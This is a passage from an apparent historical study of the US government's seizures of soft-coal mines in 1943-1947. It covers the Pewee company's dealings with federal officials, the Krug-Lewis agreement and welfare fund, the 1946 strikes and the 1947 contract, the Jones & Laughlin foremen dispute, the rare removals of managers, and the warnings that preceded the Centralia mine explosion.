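One issue was the dollar-a-day fine for strikers, which Garland believed the contract in force allowed. The other was a claim for back pay, which miners across the country were seeking for the time they had spent traveling underground between the mine entrance, or portal, and where they dug. Operators in Illinois had offered to settle these "portal-to-portal" claims for $40, and the War Labor Board had approved the sum on October 26. Garland did not want to pay it because, he explained, his mine had shipped coal in volume only since late 1941, so the tunnels were short and the miners had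 lost very little time in them.

The Deputy Administrator replied on December 16. His order on the fines was clear, and it depended on when Garland received the government's employment instructions. Those instructions bore the same date as Garland's letter, so Garland had asked about the rule before it reached him.

The deputy was much less direct about the $40. He quoted a letter of November 12 in which Ickes had told the War Labor Board that, as Secretary, he had no responsibility to pay travel claims from before November 3, the date of the government's agreement with the union. Ickes had added that full production was unlikely to return until somebody settled the claims, and that settling them at once was "the clear responsibility of the operators and the mine workers".

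Garland had written as the government's manager, but on this point the deputy answered him as a private operator. The deputy neither ordered Pewee to pay nor permitted it to refuse, though Garland could hardly have missed which choice Washington preferred. If he paid, the money would come from the company, which would have no federal order to cite afterwards. The United States Court of Claims later found that the government had imposed only one extra cost on Pewee during this seizure, for vacation pay, so it evidently did not regard the deputy's reply as an order to settle.

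Garland had not yet received that reply when he wrote again on November 26 to ask for about $5,000. This time he described himself as running the mine "for the account of the Federal Government". Under section 801.17, the mine was running for the company's account unless the Administrator had stated otherwise in writing. Garland may have misunderstood his position, or he may have hoped to shift some of the losses to the government.

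Much of the letter was about working hours. The new pay terms assumed that each miner spent 45 minutes a day traveling underground, for which he earned two-thirds of his regular rate. At Pewee the trip took about 20 minutes in one seam, and in a seam opened a few weeks earlier it took no time. The company was supposed to have the men dig coal during the leftover minutes, still at the lower rate, but they refused. The second shift would not work more than eight hours, and on November 23 the first shift gave notice that it would not either.

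The local superintendent thought the men were being reasonable, and Garland agreed. He proposed a simpler arrangement of eight hours of productive work per shift, with time and a half after forty hours a week. That way, he wrote, the company would "not require a staff of certified accountants to figure our payroll". Garland was writing to ask for an exception because the government had negotiated the terms for the whole industry. Otherwise, he and his miners could probably have settled the dispute quickly between themselves.

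The government's silence on the money had the same effect as a refusal, because the company had to pay its own way without a written order. Its silence on the hours left Garland responsible for carrying out pay terms that his miners would not accept and that he considered badly suited to his mine. The Deputy Administrator still used "an assumed 45 minutes of travel time" in his pay rulings of January 1944, despite Garland's objection.

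He had also warned that prudent business practice would be to close the mine until ceiling prices rose, but it stayed open. It produced about 42,000 tons during this seizure and lost $4,365.14 over the entire period, less than the advance he had requested for a single payday.

### Who decided what at Pewee

The table compares the formal power over each kind of decision with what Whitaker and the United States Court of Claims found happened in practice. Federal officials above the mine could in principle give orders on nearly all of these decisions.

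| Decision | Who held formal power | Who decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mining method | The regional manager could direct all operations | The company, including whether to dig on through the fault |
| Sales | The regional manager could direct sale and distribution | The company, which chose its own buyers |
| Prices | The Office of Price Administration set the ceiling | The company, which took the best price it could get |
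| Hiring | The operating manager, subject to federal orders | The company; the court recorded no federal order on hiring |
| Borrowing | The operating manager for ordinary credit; unusual debts needed the Administrator's clearance | The company, which had to find its own money |
| Wages and benefits | The War Labor Board, and the Secretary through his agreements with the union | The government, although the miners refused the longer shift |
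| Fines for striking | The Administrator and his deputy | The Deputy Administrator |

All mining companies could sign an agreement accepting sole financial responsibility for their operations, and those that signed could borrow without asking permission. Pewee never signed, so the rule on unusual debts applied to it.

Federal officials used their power where a decision might start another strike. They decided what miners earned and whether the company could punish them, and left coal production to Garland. That matched the purpose of the seizure, but it meant that nobody in government checked whether the mine was well run. The United States Court of Claims found that Pewee lost money every year from 1941 to 1949, mainly because of inadequate equipment and poor management. Garland managed the mine as the government's appointee for about two of those years.

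### How typical Pewee was

Pewee produced about 1,260 tons a week during the second seizure. The Department of Justice (1947) put national soft-coal output at about 12.5 million tons in a normal week, from some 400,000 miners, so Pewee supplied roughly one ten-thousandth of it. If Sobocinski's figure of more than 8,000 soft-coal mines is right, the average mine produced no more than about 1,600 tons a week, so Pewee's output was fairly ordinary for a single mine. Unlike the big producers, the company had only one mine, and its president answered to almost nobody.

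The evidence from Pewee is good for what it covers, because it comes from lawsuits in which each side had a reason to challenge the other. In its first case, the company argued that the government had made it keep mining after it wanted to stop, but Whitaker found no proof of this. If the government had regularly issued instructions about mining or sales, Pewee's lawyers would presumably have presented them in court, since the company wanted compensation for federal control.

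The Warner Coal Corporation, another failing company, seems to have had a similar experience. It leased two mines on the Ohio River in West Virginia. According to the federal appeals judge Soper, it ran out of money and closed them in June 1943, about six weeks after Roosevelt's first seizure order, and a court declared it bankrupt the following February. In another case about the company, which Riley cited, a federal appeals court found that government control had not interfered with the operation of its mines. Warner resembles Pewee too closely to be much evidence about healthy businesses.

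Fox's mine was also small, averaging 3,110 tons a month in 1946, but it made a good profit. Representatives of the Coal Mines Administration visited him from time to time to discuss his powers and obligations as operating manager. The court recorded less personal attention at Pewee. After Fox discharged four union members, naval personnel joined the local union president in pressing him to take them back. Hiring became a federal matter at his mine once the union objected, whereas the company kept control of it at Pewee, where no dispute over hiring reached Washington. Pewee is therefore a better guide to the government's treatment of quiet mines than of contested ones.

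The evidence for larger companies is more general. Willcox and Landis reviewed wartime seizures across many industries and concluded that government control was nominal in most cases. The exceptions they named, such as the retailer Montgomery Ward, had themselves defied a government order, which most coal operators had not done. The Regulations gave big companies no more freedom than small ones, and the same letter went to every president.

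Some of the rules would still have mattered more to a large company. One that had not signed the financial agreement needed the Administrator's clearance to pay a dividend or make a major unusual payment. This mattered little to Pewee, which had no profits to distribute, but it could have seriously restricted a company with outside shareholders. Such a company was also more likely to have a board that could refuse its president's requests, which would have set off the consent procedure that Garland never needed. A profitable company could escape the financial restrictions by signing, though, since it had less to fear from bearing its own losses.

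It is an open question whether large operators also got faster answers from Washington, but the Coal Mines Administration's correspondence in the National Archives could settle it. Some companies' own papers also survive. For example, the West Virginia and Regional History Center has a Scotia Coal Company folder, *U.S. Government, 1942-1947*, that spans all the coal seizures.

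## Wages, strikes and contracts under government possession

Company presidents kept control of most matters at seized mines. The government regularly took over only decisions about wages and other labor terms, starting in November 1943, when Ickes first signed a contract with the union.

### The memorandum of November 1943

When Roosevelt seized the mines for the second time, on November 1, 1943, he directed Ickes to offer the miners' representatives a contract that would last as long as the government held the mines. Its terms had to follow an opinion that the War Labor Board had issued six days earlier in a case between the union and the Illinois coal operators, and Ickes had to submit any agreement with the union to the Board for approval.

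Ickes and Lewis signed a memorandum of agreement on November 3. Lewis had refused to take the miners' demands to the Board that spring, but he now accepted terms based on one of its opinions. The contract was with the government, and no operator had to sign it.

The new terms included the travel pay that Pewee's president, Frank Garland, thought badly suited to his mine. Miners received two-thirds of their regular rate for an assumed 45 minutes of travel, equal to half an hour's ordinary pay, however long the trip took. A single figure was easy to apply to thousands of mines, but it suited some much better than others.

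Federal officials then told managers how to apply the agreement, through the employment instructions of November 20 and the Deputy Administrator's later rulings on pay and fines. Normally, a union committee and the mine's management settled many such questions themselves, because conditions underground changed daily. Roosevelt had told Ickes to keep the customary grievance procedure, so the two sides could still argue about how a rule applied to a particular miner. But a manager who wanted a different rule had to ask Washington, as Pewee's president did without success.

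### The Krug-Lewis agreement

By 1946 Lewis had good reason to expect more from the government than from the operators. According to Brinley, the threat of seizure did not influence the union's policy that spring, because the union had already gained a generous contract from the seizures of 1943 and 1945.

Negotiations with the operators opened in Washington on March 12, and Lewis refused to discuss wages until they accepted the idea of a health and welfare fund. The operators offered a raise of 18.5 cents an hour, about the amount that had settled strikes in other industries that winter. They would not discuss the fund, which they considered a matter for legislatures.

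Miners paid for medical care through wage deductions, but the operators handled the money. In arguing for the fund, Lewis said that injured miners often could not see any doctor except the company's, who was then the only medical witness when they claimed compensation. He also estimated that 50,000 living men had been injured too badly to keep mining, and said that none had received help to train for other work. In May he asked the operators to pay 7 percent of their payrolls into the fund, which the union would run. The operators put the cost at $70 million a year and said the union was trying to impose a tax.

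Truman asked both sides to accept arbitration. The operators agreed to arbitrate only wages and hours. In a letter to Truman, reprinted by Wieck, they called the welfare fund, the union's safety demands and the unionization of foremen "functions of management" and refused to arbitrate them. The union turned down arbitration. Truman seized the mines on May 21, and Krug then negotiated with Lewis over the subjects the operators had refused to arbitrate.

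Krug and Lewis signed their contract at the White House on May 29. It covered the period of government possession and carried forward the industry's 1945 contract with several changes. Miners got a raise of $1.85 a day. This probably matched the operators' offer of 18.5 cents an hour, since a nine-hour day with the last two hours at time and a half earns ten hours' pay. Vacation pay rose from $75 to $100, and miners also got a federal safety code.

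The welfare and retirement fund was the most important change. The operating manager had to pay five cents into it for every ton of coal produced from June 1. The money was for miners and their families who lost income through sickness, disability, death or retirement, and for related welfare purposes. The Coal Mines Administrator and Lewis would each appoint one trustee, and those two would choose a third. At that summer's output of about 12 million tons a week, the payments would have come to about $31 million a year, less than half of what Lewis had asked for.

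Miners waited a long time for benefits from the welfare fund. By February 1947 it held $13.5 million in a New York bank, in the name of a Navy supply official, but still had no trustees. Brinley writes that the first payments went to families of the men killed in the Centralia mine explosion that March.

Lewis would choose the trustees of a separate medical and hospital fund, which would take over the deductions from miners' wages. This was less of a defeat for the operators, who had offered in May to give the union those deductions.

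Krug also barred managers from fining miners without the Administrator's authorization, and any fines had to go to the medical fund. Many smaller demands remained unmet. Later in 1946, for example, a local union in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, was still asking that the company pay for miners' tools and explosives.

The Office of Price Administration let the operators pass on much of the cost by raising coal prices about 40 cents a ton. The average miner had produced 5.78 tons a day in 1945, so the wage increase added roughly 32 cents to the cost of a ton and the welfare fund added five cents. The higher price should have covered both on average, but a poorly equipped mine that produced less coal per man would have done worse.

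The day after the signing, the operators protested to Krug that the agreement was unfair and ruinous. They objected to the safety terms and the overtime pay, and complained that they had no say in choosing the trustee who would represent their side. Krug would return a mine once its owner had signed a contract with the union on the same terms, but few owners signed. In March 1947 the president of a large southern company still said that southern operators wanted their mines back but would not sign a contract written by someone else.

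### Production before and after the contract

Possession on its own did little to get coal mined. Miners struck twice in June 1943 while the government held the mines. May 1946 provides a better test, because Brinley reports how many mines were working before and after the seizure. About a month into the strike, some 200 of the country's 4,200 mines were producing coal, or about one in twenty. The share was about the same just before Krug and Lewis signed their contract, when the government had held the mines for about a week and 227 of the 4,109 seized mines were working.

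Other events that month complicate the comparison. On May 10 Lewis had announced a two-week truce that let miners return to work on condition that any later gains be backdated. The truce was failing before the seizure, and on May 19 only 25,000 of Pennsylvania's 100,000 miners were at work. A railroad strike then left many mines without cars to load. But when the truce expired, the few miners still working stopped too, although the government now held the mines and had asked them to keep working.

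Output recovered after the contract. By late summer the roughly 3,000 mines the government still held were producing 12 million tons a week, close to a record for the season. Most miners were working six days a week.

The United States Court of Claims gave possession more credit, finding that the government had ended the strikes at Pewee by taking the mine. Elsewhere in the same opinion, however, it attributed the return to work to the seizure and "the other steps" the government took, which presumably included the contracts. Possession still mattered because Krug could offer the miners a contract only while he held the mines, and the operators would not have signed the one he offered.

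### The strike of November 1946

The return to work lasted less than six months. In the summer of 1946 the union and the Coal Mines Administration disagreed about two terms of the new contract. The union thought each employer owed a share of the $100 vacation pay to miners who had changed jobs during the year, but the Administrator told managers not to pay men who had left. The union also wanted to weigh coal for the welfare fund before cleaning and screening, while the Administrator used the railroads' weights, which gave the fund less money.

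An arbitrator in Illinois decided the vacation question in the union's favor, and Collisson, who had succeeded Moreell as Administrator, later applied the decision to every seized soft-coal mine. By then Lewis wanted much more. On October 21 he wrote to Krug that the government had breached the contract, and demanded a conference on November 1 to renegotiate wages, hours and other terms. (Brinley dates the start of this dispute to October 14, but Lewis's letter refers to a meeting on October 19.)

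Whether Lewis could reopen the contract depended on how to read its first section, which preserved the terms of the 1945 contract except where the new one changed them. The 1945 contract had let either side call a conference on ten days' notice. After fifteen days of talks, either side could end the contract on five days' notice. Lewis argued that these rights had survived. Krug replied that the new contract covered the whole period of government possession, so neither side could end it sooner.

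Truman did not want a coal strike just before the congressional elections on November 5. On October 29 Attorney General Tom Clark advised that Lewis could reopen the contract, and Collisson opened talks with the union on November 1. Krug was traveling in the West and did not join the talks until November 11, when the union put its demands to him directly, including a cut in the standard week from 54 hours to 40 with no loss of pay.

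Krug refused to negotiate these demands and told Lewis to take them to the mine owners. He proposed that the union and the operators negotiate for two months. For the first month, wages and coal prices would stay as they were. After that the operators could raise prices, and any wage increase would be backdated to December 16. If the talks failed, the owners would still get their mines back on January 16. The operators accepted. In a statement of November 15, published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman called the plan fair and said that coal was the only important private industry in which the government "now replaces a party to normal collective bargaining".

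Lewis answered that the miners already had a contract with the government and would not deal with "parties who have no status under the contract". He gave notice that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. Truman said Attorney General Clark had now advised him that the contract could not be reopened unless both sides consented. Clark had reached the opposite conclusion 17 days earlier, a week before the election.

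On November 17 Collisson ordered the operating manager of every seized mine to keep it open and to post notices asking the miners to continue working. The next day Judge T. Alan Goldsborough, of the federal district court in Washington, ordered Lewis and the union not to keep the termination notice in effect or encourage a strike. Lewis made no public statement and did not withdraw the notice. He had not formally called a strike, but under the miners' custom of "no contract, no work" he did not need to. On November 19, before the contract's supposed end, 80,000 miners had stopped work, and the general walkout began at midnight on the 20th.

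The government prepared for a long shortage. Officials ordered railroads to cut passenger service on coal-burning trains by a quarter and limited coal-heated federal buildings to 68 degrees. The War Department said that it would cooperate if the Coal Mines Administrator asked, but that it had received no request.

Collisson's agency also approved "numerous" requests from operators to fine individual strikers, according to Wieck. The fines were a weak threat because the contract sent the money to a medical fund run by the union's trustees.

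On December 3 Goldsborough found Lewis and the union in contempt, and the next day he fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000. Lewis ended the strike on December 7, after 17 days. He told the miners to work until March 31, 1947, on the same terms as before, saying the Supreme Court should be able to consider the case without the pressure of a coal shortage. The Court upheld the contempt convictions in March, and Lewis withdrew his termination notice.

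The strike ended with no change in the miners' pay or hours. The threat to the union's treasury probably did more to end it than government possession of the mines, although possession had given the government a contract to defend in court.

### Why neither side had to settle

Neither side had much need for an agreement at the September 1946 conference. Lewis made no demands. He said he had been waiting since March for a firm offer from the operators, and that the government could return the mines the next day if it wished. The miners had a contract with terms that many operators still rejected, so the union could wait for a better one.

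Many operators could wait too, because their managers still ran the mines and the price increase covered much of the cost of the new contract. Lewis told a Senate committee in March 1947 that the owners were very satisfied with government possession because they had earned record profits in 1946. Lewis was not a neutral witness, but a union local in Dilles Bottom, Ohio, had seen the same problem months earlier. It proposed that all profits go to the U.S. Treasury if the operators' refusal to accept the contract forced the government to keep the mines. That would have given owners of profitable mines a strong reason to settle.

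The southern operators also hoped that delay would improve their position. In December 1946 they wanted to wait for the Supreme Court's decision and for Congress to consider new labor laws. When Edward Burke, the head of their association, suggested during the strike that they might negotiate if Lewis called it off, the association's directors forced him to resign. The northern operators and the steel companies with their own mines were more willing to negotiate, but they had been unwilling to settle without the southerners.

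The White House may have discouraged a settlement as well. Early in December, some operators were reportedly close to a deal with Lewis in secret talks. New York Post columnist Victor Riesel, whose account Wieck cites, reported that the plan collapsed when word came that Truman wanted no settlement until the court had "slapped down" Lewis. This is one journalist's account of private negotiations, but it fits Truman's mid-November decision to fight Lewis by every available means.

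Van Kleeck concluded in her introduction to Wieck's chronology that seizure had lessened both sides' responsibility for reaching an agreement. Truman argued similarly in November that the government could not bargain in place of private management without interfering with true collective bargaining. They were probably right about the months after May 1946, when government possession reduced what both sides lost by continuing the deadlock. But the two sides had also failed to agree during the ten weeks before the seizure, although for most of that time a strike was costing miners their wages and operators their sales.

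### The contract of July 1947

This changed as the government's legal authority neared its end. On April 29, 1947, Collisson brought the two sides together and told them that the Coal Mines Administration would not ask Congress to extend its power beyond June 30. After that, the operators would need a contract of their own to keep the miners at work.

Lewis stopped insisting on a single negotiation for the whole industry and let the southern owners bargain separately. He did so after a study he had commissioned found that they controlled only 27 percent of production, if the southern mines of northern companies counted as northern. Both sets of talks broke off around the start of June, while the parties waited to see whether Congress would pass the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions. Congress enacted it over Truman's veto on June 23, and about 250,000 miners stopped work in protest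 within three days.

By then U.S. Steel and the Pittsburgh Consolidation Coal Company, the two largest producers, had insisted on new talks. Most mines were due to be idle when government possession ended because the miners' annual vacation ran from June 28 to July 8. This gave the two sides another week before a strike could begin. The northern operators and the steel companies signed on July 8. The southern operators signed the same contract the next day, and by July 11 it covered more than 99 percent of the country's soft-coal production.

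| Issue | Operators' position, spring 1946 | Krug-Lewis agreement, May 1946 | Contract of July 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 18.5 cents more an hour | $1.85 more a day | $13.40 a day |
| Working day | Premium pay only after 40 hours a week | Nine hours | Eight hours |
| Welfare fund | Rejected; offered a smaller fund for accident hardship, with joint contributions | Five cents a ton from the operators | Ten cents a ton from the operators |
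| Control of the fund | An independent agency, such as the Red Cross | One government trustee, one union trustee and a third chosen by those two | Equal representation for operators and union |
| Unionization of foremen | Refused | Follow the National Labor Relations Board | Foremen excluded |

The daily wage in the last column is Brinley's figure. It is $1.55 more than he says the union had asked for in May, so the operators who waited for Congress to weaken the union did not save money on pay. The union also ended the old penalties for striking. A new clause required miners to work only when they were "able and willing" and was meant to protect the union from lawsuits over unauthorized strikes.

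Brinley calls this essentially the contract that the union had demanded in March 1946, apart from what the Taft-Hartley Act prohibited. The act ruled out a welfare fund run by the union alone and kept foremen out of the contract, both important points for which the operators had fought hard. They won both through Congress after failing for more than a year to win either at the bargaining table. But they agreed to pay into the fund at twice the rate that Krug had accepted in 1946.

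## What happened when companies refused to comply

Until July 1947 most operators had to operate under terms that Krug had signed without them. Many protested, and at least one large company sued. If a company disobeyed, the Coal Mines Administration could take control of its mine away from the company's managers, but it seems to have done this rarely.

### The powers held in reserve

Ickes provided for four kinds of trouble in the Regulations.

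| Problem | What federal officials could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| A company would not cooperate | Appoint an outsider as operating manager | The Administrator |
| A company refused its consent to something the manager wanted to do | Direct the manager to go ahead anyway | The Administrator, after a report through the regional manager |
| A company would not cooperate and the matter was urgent | Give the mine instructions at once | The regional manager, who told Washington afterwards |
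| The operating manager was unsatisfactory | End his appointment by giving him notice | The Administrator |

Only the regional manager's decision could be made without asking Washington first. The Deputy Administrator could make the other three in the Administrator's place.

A company that refused consent might only want a specific federal order, so that it could later claim for any damage the order caused, and not mean to defy the government. Officials who ran seized trucking companies in 1944 openly allowed for this. A company could protest any order it did not want to take responsibility for, and the federal manager then suspended the order for that company until he specifically directed it to comply, according to Willcox and Landis.

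The government used harsher methods in other industries. In April 1944 it forcibly removed Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, from his Chicago office. A government official ran the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad as receiver for most of the war. The government had seized both companies because of their own defiance. Willcox and Landis note that when a company had disobeyed the War Labor Board, the President's seizure order omitted the usual clause keeping existing managers in place. Every coal order included that clause, because the miners or their foremen had stopped work and the companies had not disobeyed anyone.

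### Jones & Laughlin and the foremen's union

Time called the unionization of foremen the biggest issue between the coal companies and the United Mine Workers. The companies did not want foremen, who gave miners their orders and enforced the safety rules, to owe loyalty to the miners' union. Foremen who joined the union's division for supervisors swore the same oath as the miners, which included a promise to stop work whenever the union called on them to.

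The Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation took this issue to court. Its four captive mines in southwestern Pennsylvania produced more than a million tons of coal a year for its steel plants. In April 1946, 115 of about 160 eligible supervisors at the mines voted for the union and 23 against, according to *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* (1946), a decision by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that ran union elections. The Board certified the union as the supervisors' representative on May 27, five days after Krug took the mines. The company refused to bargain with the union from the next day on.

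The government did not need the company's agreement. Moreell, who was running the program for Krug, recognized the union himself and signed a contract with it that changed the supervisors' terms of employment for as long as the government held the mines. The National Wage Stabilization Board, which had taken over the work of the War Labor Board, ordered the changes on July 30, and Truman approved them on August 7. The company had no contract with the union, and a week later it was still telling the union that it had no right to represent the supervisors.

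Jones & Laughlin asked a federal court in Washington to stop Krug and Moreell from dealing with the union. The company accepted that the seizure was legal and objected only to how the government was using the mines. The district court ruled against the company in late June. In August the appeals court refused to block the government's contract with the union while it considered the case, and in December it also ruled against the company.

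In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers* (1946), appeals judge Clark (not Attorney General Tom Clark) reasoned that any employer could recognize a union voluntarily. Jones & Laughlin could have done so when it ran the mines, so the government could do so while it ran them. The company's real complaint was that it would never have chosen to recognize the union, but under Clark's reasoning that choice now belonged to the government.

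Clark added that the company could withdraw from the government's program at any time and claim just compensation, the payment the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Withdrawing would not have given the company its mines back. Clark did not say who would then have run them, but the Administrator would presumably have had to find an outsider. Neither Clark nor the National Labor Relations Board mentioned any change of managers, so the company's own people probably kept running the mines throughout the dispute.

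Moreell had little reason to punish the company for suing, because he also wanted the courts to settle the question. Time credited him with setting up a test case for the Supreme Court as part of his effort to return the mines to their owners. The National Labor Relations Board said he was as anxious for a ruling as the company was.

The company also argued that unionized foremen would be slower to discipline miners for breaking safety rules. At one of its mines, foremen issued 96 disciplinary slips in the second half of 1943 and 24 in the first half of 1946, while accidents per half-year rose from 26 to 48. The foremen had begun to organize in 1944. But the Board's majority pointed out most of the fall in discipline came during 1944, when the accident rate hardly changed. James Reynolds, who dissented, thought the figures showed that foremen had become reluctant to discipline fellow union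 members. The figures cover only two mines, so other causes are hard to rule out.

On December 30 the Board ordered Jones & Laughlin to bargain with the union. The company had asked how it could obey such an order while federal officials controlled its mines, and the Board replied that Moreell's agency was very unlikely to interfere. *Eastern Gas & Fuel Associates v. National Labor Relations Board* notes that on May 19, 1947, the Supreme Court declined to review the company's suit against Krug and Moreell. The Court had already upheld foremen's right to bargain in a case about the Packard car company. Five weeks after the Court declined to review the suit, the Taft-Hartley Act gave Jones & Laughlin most of what it wanted.

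### The southern operators and the welfare fund

The southern operators opposed the Krug-Lewis agreement most firmly. At the September 1946 conference they opposed the federal safety code, the welfare fund and the unionization of foremen, while the northern operators were ready to discuss all three. In October, when Collisson applied the Illinois arbitrator's decision on vacation pay to every seized soft-coal mine, operators accused him of "appeasement", and the National Coal Association called his order "unwarranted and illegal", according to Wieck.

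The southern operators could refuse to sign a contract with the union without disobeying any federal order.

Krug's agreement required every operating manager to make the welfare payments, so withholding them would have been a more direct challenge. It is uncertain whether southern companies did so. Wieck's chronology for May to mid-November 1946 records many protests from operators, but no case of a company withholding payments or a naval officer replacing a company president.

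The size of the fund is consistent with a southern boycott but is not good evidence of one. At five cents a ton and 12 million tons a week, managers should have paid in about $19 million between June 1946 and the end of January 1947, allowing for the November strike. The fund held only $13.5 million in February. Southern owners controlled about 27 percent of production, so a complete southern boycott would have left a gap of roughly this size. But so would a delay of about two months in payments, and output may also have been lower than 12 million tons in some weeks.

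### The removal of Ralph Fox

The clearest example of a removal is that of Ralph Fox, a West Virginia mine owner with a much smaller company, who had never agreed to serve as operating manager. Naval officers removed him in January 1947.

Fox's removal shows that the Administration would act against an owner at his own mine, but it acted slowly, since Fox had asked to be released the previous August. The mine was so small that one competent outsider could probably have run it. The Administration may have delayed because it had trouble finding that person, or because it saw no urgency while the mine was producing coal.

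### The second seizure of Carter's mines

The Administrator could remove a manager only while the government possessed the mine. In the summer of 1946, the Administration put its possession of the Carter Coal Company's mines in doubt.

The doubt about the government's hold on Carter's mines came from Order CMAN T-4, in which Moreell's office ended possession of certain mines as of June 3. In the second seizure order, Executive Order 9758 of July 19 (reproduced by the Truman Library), Truman did not say who had raised the doubt or whether Moreell had meant to release Carter's mines.

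Whether government possession ended on June 3 affected 46 days of operation. The Krug-Lewis agreement applied to a mine only while the government held it, so if possession had ended that day, Carter could have argued that it did not owe the new wages or welfare payments afterward. Federal officials would also have had no authority over the company's managers.

Truman made a new finding, as the War Labor Disputes Act required, that strikes or threatened strikes were interrupting production, and directed Krug to take possession of the mines again. This secured the government's position from July 19, but Truman did not declare that the government had held the mines all along, so the earlier weeks remained open to argument. Krug could perhaps have retaken the mines himself, since Truman's May order covered any soft-coal mine with an actual or threatened strike, but a new presidential order gave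 the company less to dispute.

The episode looks more like a paperwork mistake than a dispute with a company. Truman did not accuse Carter of disobeying anyone, and he again told Krug to keep the managers in place as far as possible. He also allowed the Secretary of War to protect the mines and their workers if Krug asked.

### Why removals seem to have been rare

One explanation is that the threat of removal was enough to make managers obey. A company president who lost his federal post would keep his title, but someone else would run his mine. Avery's removal from Montgomery Ward had been front-page news, so executives knew that the government was willing to use force. The Supreme Court also treated the right to remove managers as important when it upheld the contempt convictions of Lewis and the union. But Chief Justice Vinson's opinion for the Court concerned whether the government controlled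 the mines. The government could have had that control without removing anyone, so the opinion is poor evidence that managers obeyed because they feared for their posts.

The other explanation is that the government had too few people who could take over. In late summer 1946 it still held about 3,000 mines, and most of the naval officers known to have worked for the program were busy with the medical survey. If all the southern owners had refused to cooperate and their mines were of average size, the Administrator would have had to find managers for about 800 mines. One outsider could have supervised several mines, and some managers might have come from the companies' own staffs, but the Administrator would still have needed a great many.

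Willcox and Landis wanted officials to dismiss uncooperative executives at once, bar them from company property if necessary and stop their salaries. But they thought no government could use dismissals to solve a refusal by a large part of management. They conceded that the plant would then have to shut down, just as it would if the workers refused. A shutdown would have defeated the purpose of seizing the coal mines. In January 1947 the Department of Justice argued that a 60-day coal stoppage would put some five million people out of work.

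Fear of removal and a shortage of replacements are both plausible explanations, but for different kinds of refusal. The Administrator could credibly threaten one stubborn president, because he needed only one replacement, but not hundreds of companies acting together. The southern operators were organized well enough to act together, but they had little reason to take the risk when they could wait for Congress. They could object to almost everything the government did without disobeying it, which probably explains more of the record than either of the other explanations.

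Researchers could test these explanations against the Coal Mines Administration's letters to companies, which survive in the National Archives. If the threat worked, the letters should show refusals followed by a warning and then prompt compliance. If the government lacked replacements, they should show refusals that it ignored or officials searching for someone to run a mine. If companies had little reason to disobey, there should be few refusals.

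The welfare fund's accounts would also help if they list payments by company. Researchers could use them to identify any southern operator that stopped paying, then check the letters to see whether it started again after a warning or only after someone else took over its mine.

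## Mine safety and the Centralia explosion

The Administrator seldom used his power over operating managers, which covered safety as well as labor terms. On March 25, 1947, ten months after Krug and Lewis signed their agreement, an explosion killed 111 men at a seized mine in southern Illinois. State and federal inspectors had reported the mine's hazards for years.

### Who was responsible for safety

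Before the agreement, the federal government could inspect coal mines but could not require repairs. Until 1941, Bureau of Mines officials needed the owner's consent even to enter a mine, and after that the owner could still ignore their recommendations, as van Kleeck explained in her introduction to Wieck's chronology. States had their own mining laws and inspectors, but some enforced their laws more strictly than others.

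Krug and Lewis added a federal safety program. The director of the Bureau would issue a Federal Mine Safety Code, and his inspectors would check mines against it. The Coal Mines Administrator could take action against an operating manager who delayed correcting a violation. At each mine, a union safety committee would help look for violations and could require the manager to take men out of any area where it "believes that immediate danger exists". The union paid committee members for their time.

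State law still applied to a seized mine, so state inspectors kept visiting too. The operating manager had to get the repairs done.

The operators had objected to giving the Bureau compulsory powers, but in practice its inspectors could not order repairs. They reported violations, and the Coal Mines Administration, which like the Bureau was under Krug, decided what to do about them.

Krug announced the code on July 26, 1946. It had more than 300 standards, according to NHD's *Krug-Lewis Agreement*, and almost no mine met all of them. According to Chronicle (Levin)'s *Miners to Mourn Dead Comrades* (1947), Lewis told reporters that the Bureau had made 3,723 inspections since July 29 and found an average of 27 violations at each. That comes to about 100,000 violations in eight months. He also cited Bureau statistics showing that 3,345 inspections in 1946 had found only two mines in full compliance,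 according to Wilmington Morning Star's *Safety & Coal Mines* (1947). Since nearly every mine was breaking the code, the Administrator could not identify the most dangerous ones just by checking which had violations.

### The explosion at Centralia No. 5

Mining constantly produces coal dust, which can explode if ignited in the air. A company can reduce the danger by removing the dust, wetting it where machines cut the coal, or covering it with powdered rock, which does not burn.

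The Centralia Coal Company had done little to control coal dust at its No. 5 mine. Bureau of Mines investigators, whose account appears in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*, found the mine exceedingly dry, with heavy deposits of coal dust on the roadways, roof and timbers. The company had not used water against the dust and had made very little effort to clear it away. It had spread rock dust along the tunnels used for hauling coal, but stopped 500 to 1,000 feet short of where men were digging. It had put none in the rooms where they took out most of the coal.

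The company's blasting methods made this worse. Near the end of each shift, workers called shot firers lit fuses to explosive charges in the coal. They had sealed the drill holes partly with coal cuttings, which could burn. Most of the other men were waiting underground on the cars that would carry them to the shaft, so that the shot firers could ride out with them.

At 3:26 p.m. on March 25, an explosive charge apparently misfired and ignited coal dust in the mine. There were 142 men inside. Burns and the blast killed 65 of them, and poisonous gas killed another 46.

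The explosion died out where it reached the rock-dusted tunnels, which is good evidence that more rock dust would at least have limited it. Blasting after the men had left would probably have saved nearly all of them, even with the coal dust still there, because only the shot firers would have been underground. The investigators concluded that the coal dust and the blasting procedure violated both Illinois law and the federal code.

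### Five years of warnings

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they reported | Who received it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1942 to 1947 | Driscoll Scanlan, state inspector | Dangerous coal dust that could explode | The Illinois Department of Mines and Minerals, which wrote to the company | The company did not comply |
| From 1942 | Federal inspectors | The same violations | The company | The company did not comply |
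| March 3, 1946 | Four officials of the local union | The state was not enforcing its mining laws, and the dust might explode | Governor Dwight Green | Green's investigators thought the complaint exaggerated |
| Early November 1946 | Federal inspectors | Too much coal dust, poor ventilation, blasting with men underground | The Interior Department; Lewis also knew of the report | The Administration waited for the Bureau's next inspection |
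| About March 18, 1947 | State and federal inspectors, separately | Unsafe conditions | Probably the company | The mine kept working |

Much of what is known about the state's part comes from John Bartlow Martin, a freelance journalist whose article on the disaster filled 28 pages of Harper's magazine in March 1948. Boomhower (2018), in *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster*, describes how Martin went through the files of the Department of Mines and Minerals in Springfield. Robert Medill, who ran the department, had not seen Scanlan's first thirteen reports. His deputy handled them and read only some. The department then mailed form letters to the company's Chicago office, agreeing with Scanlan's findings, but Martin wrote that the company did not reply.

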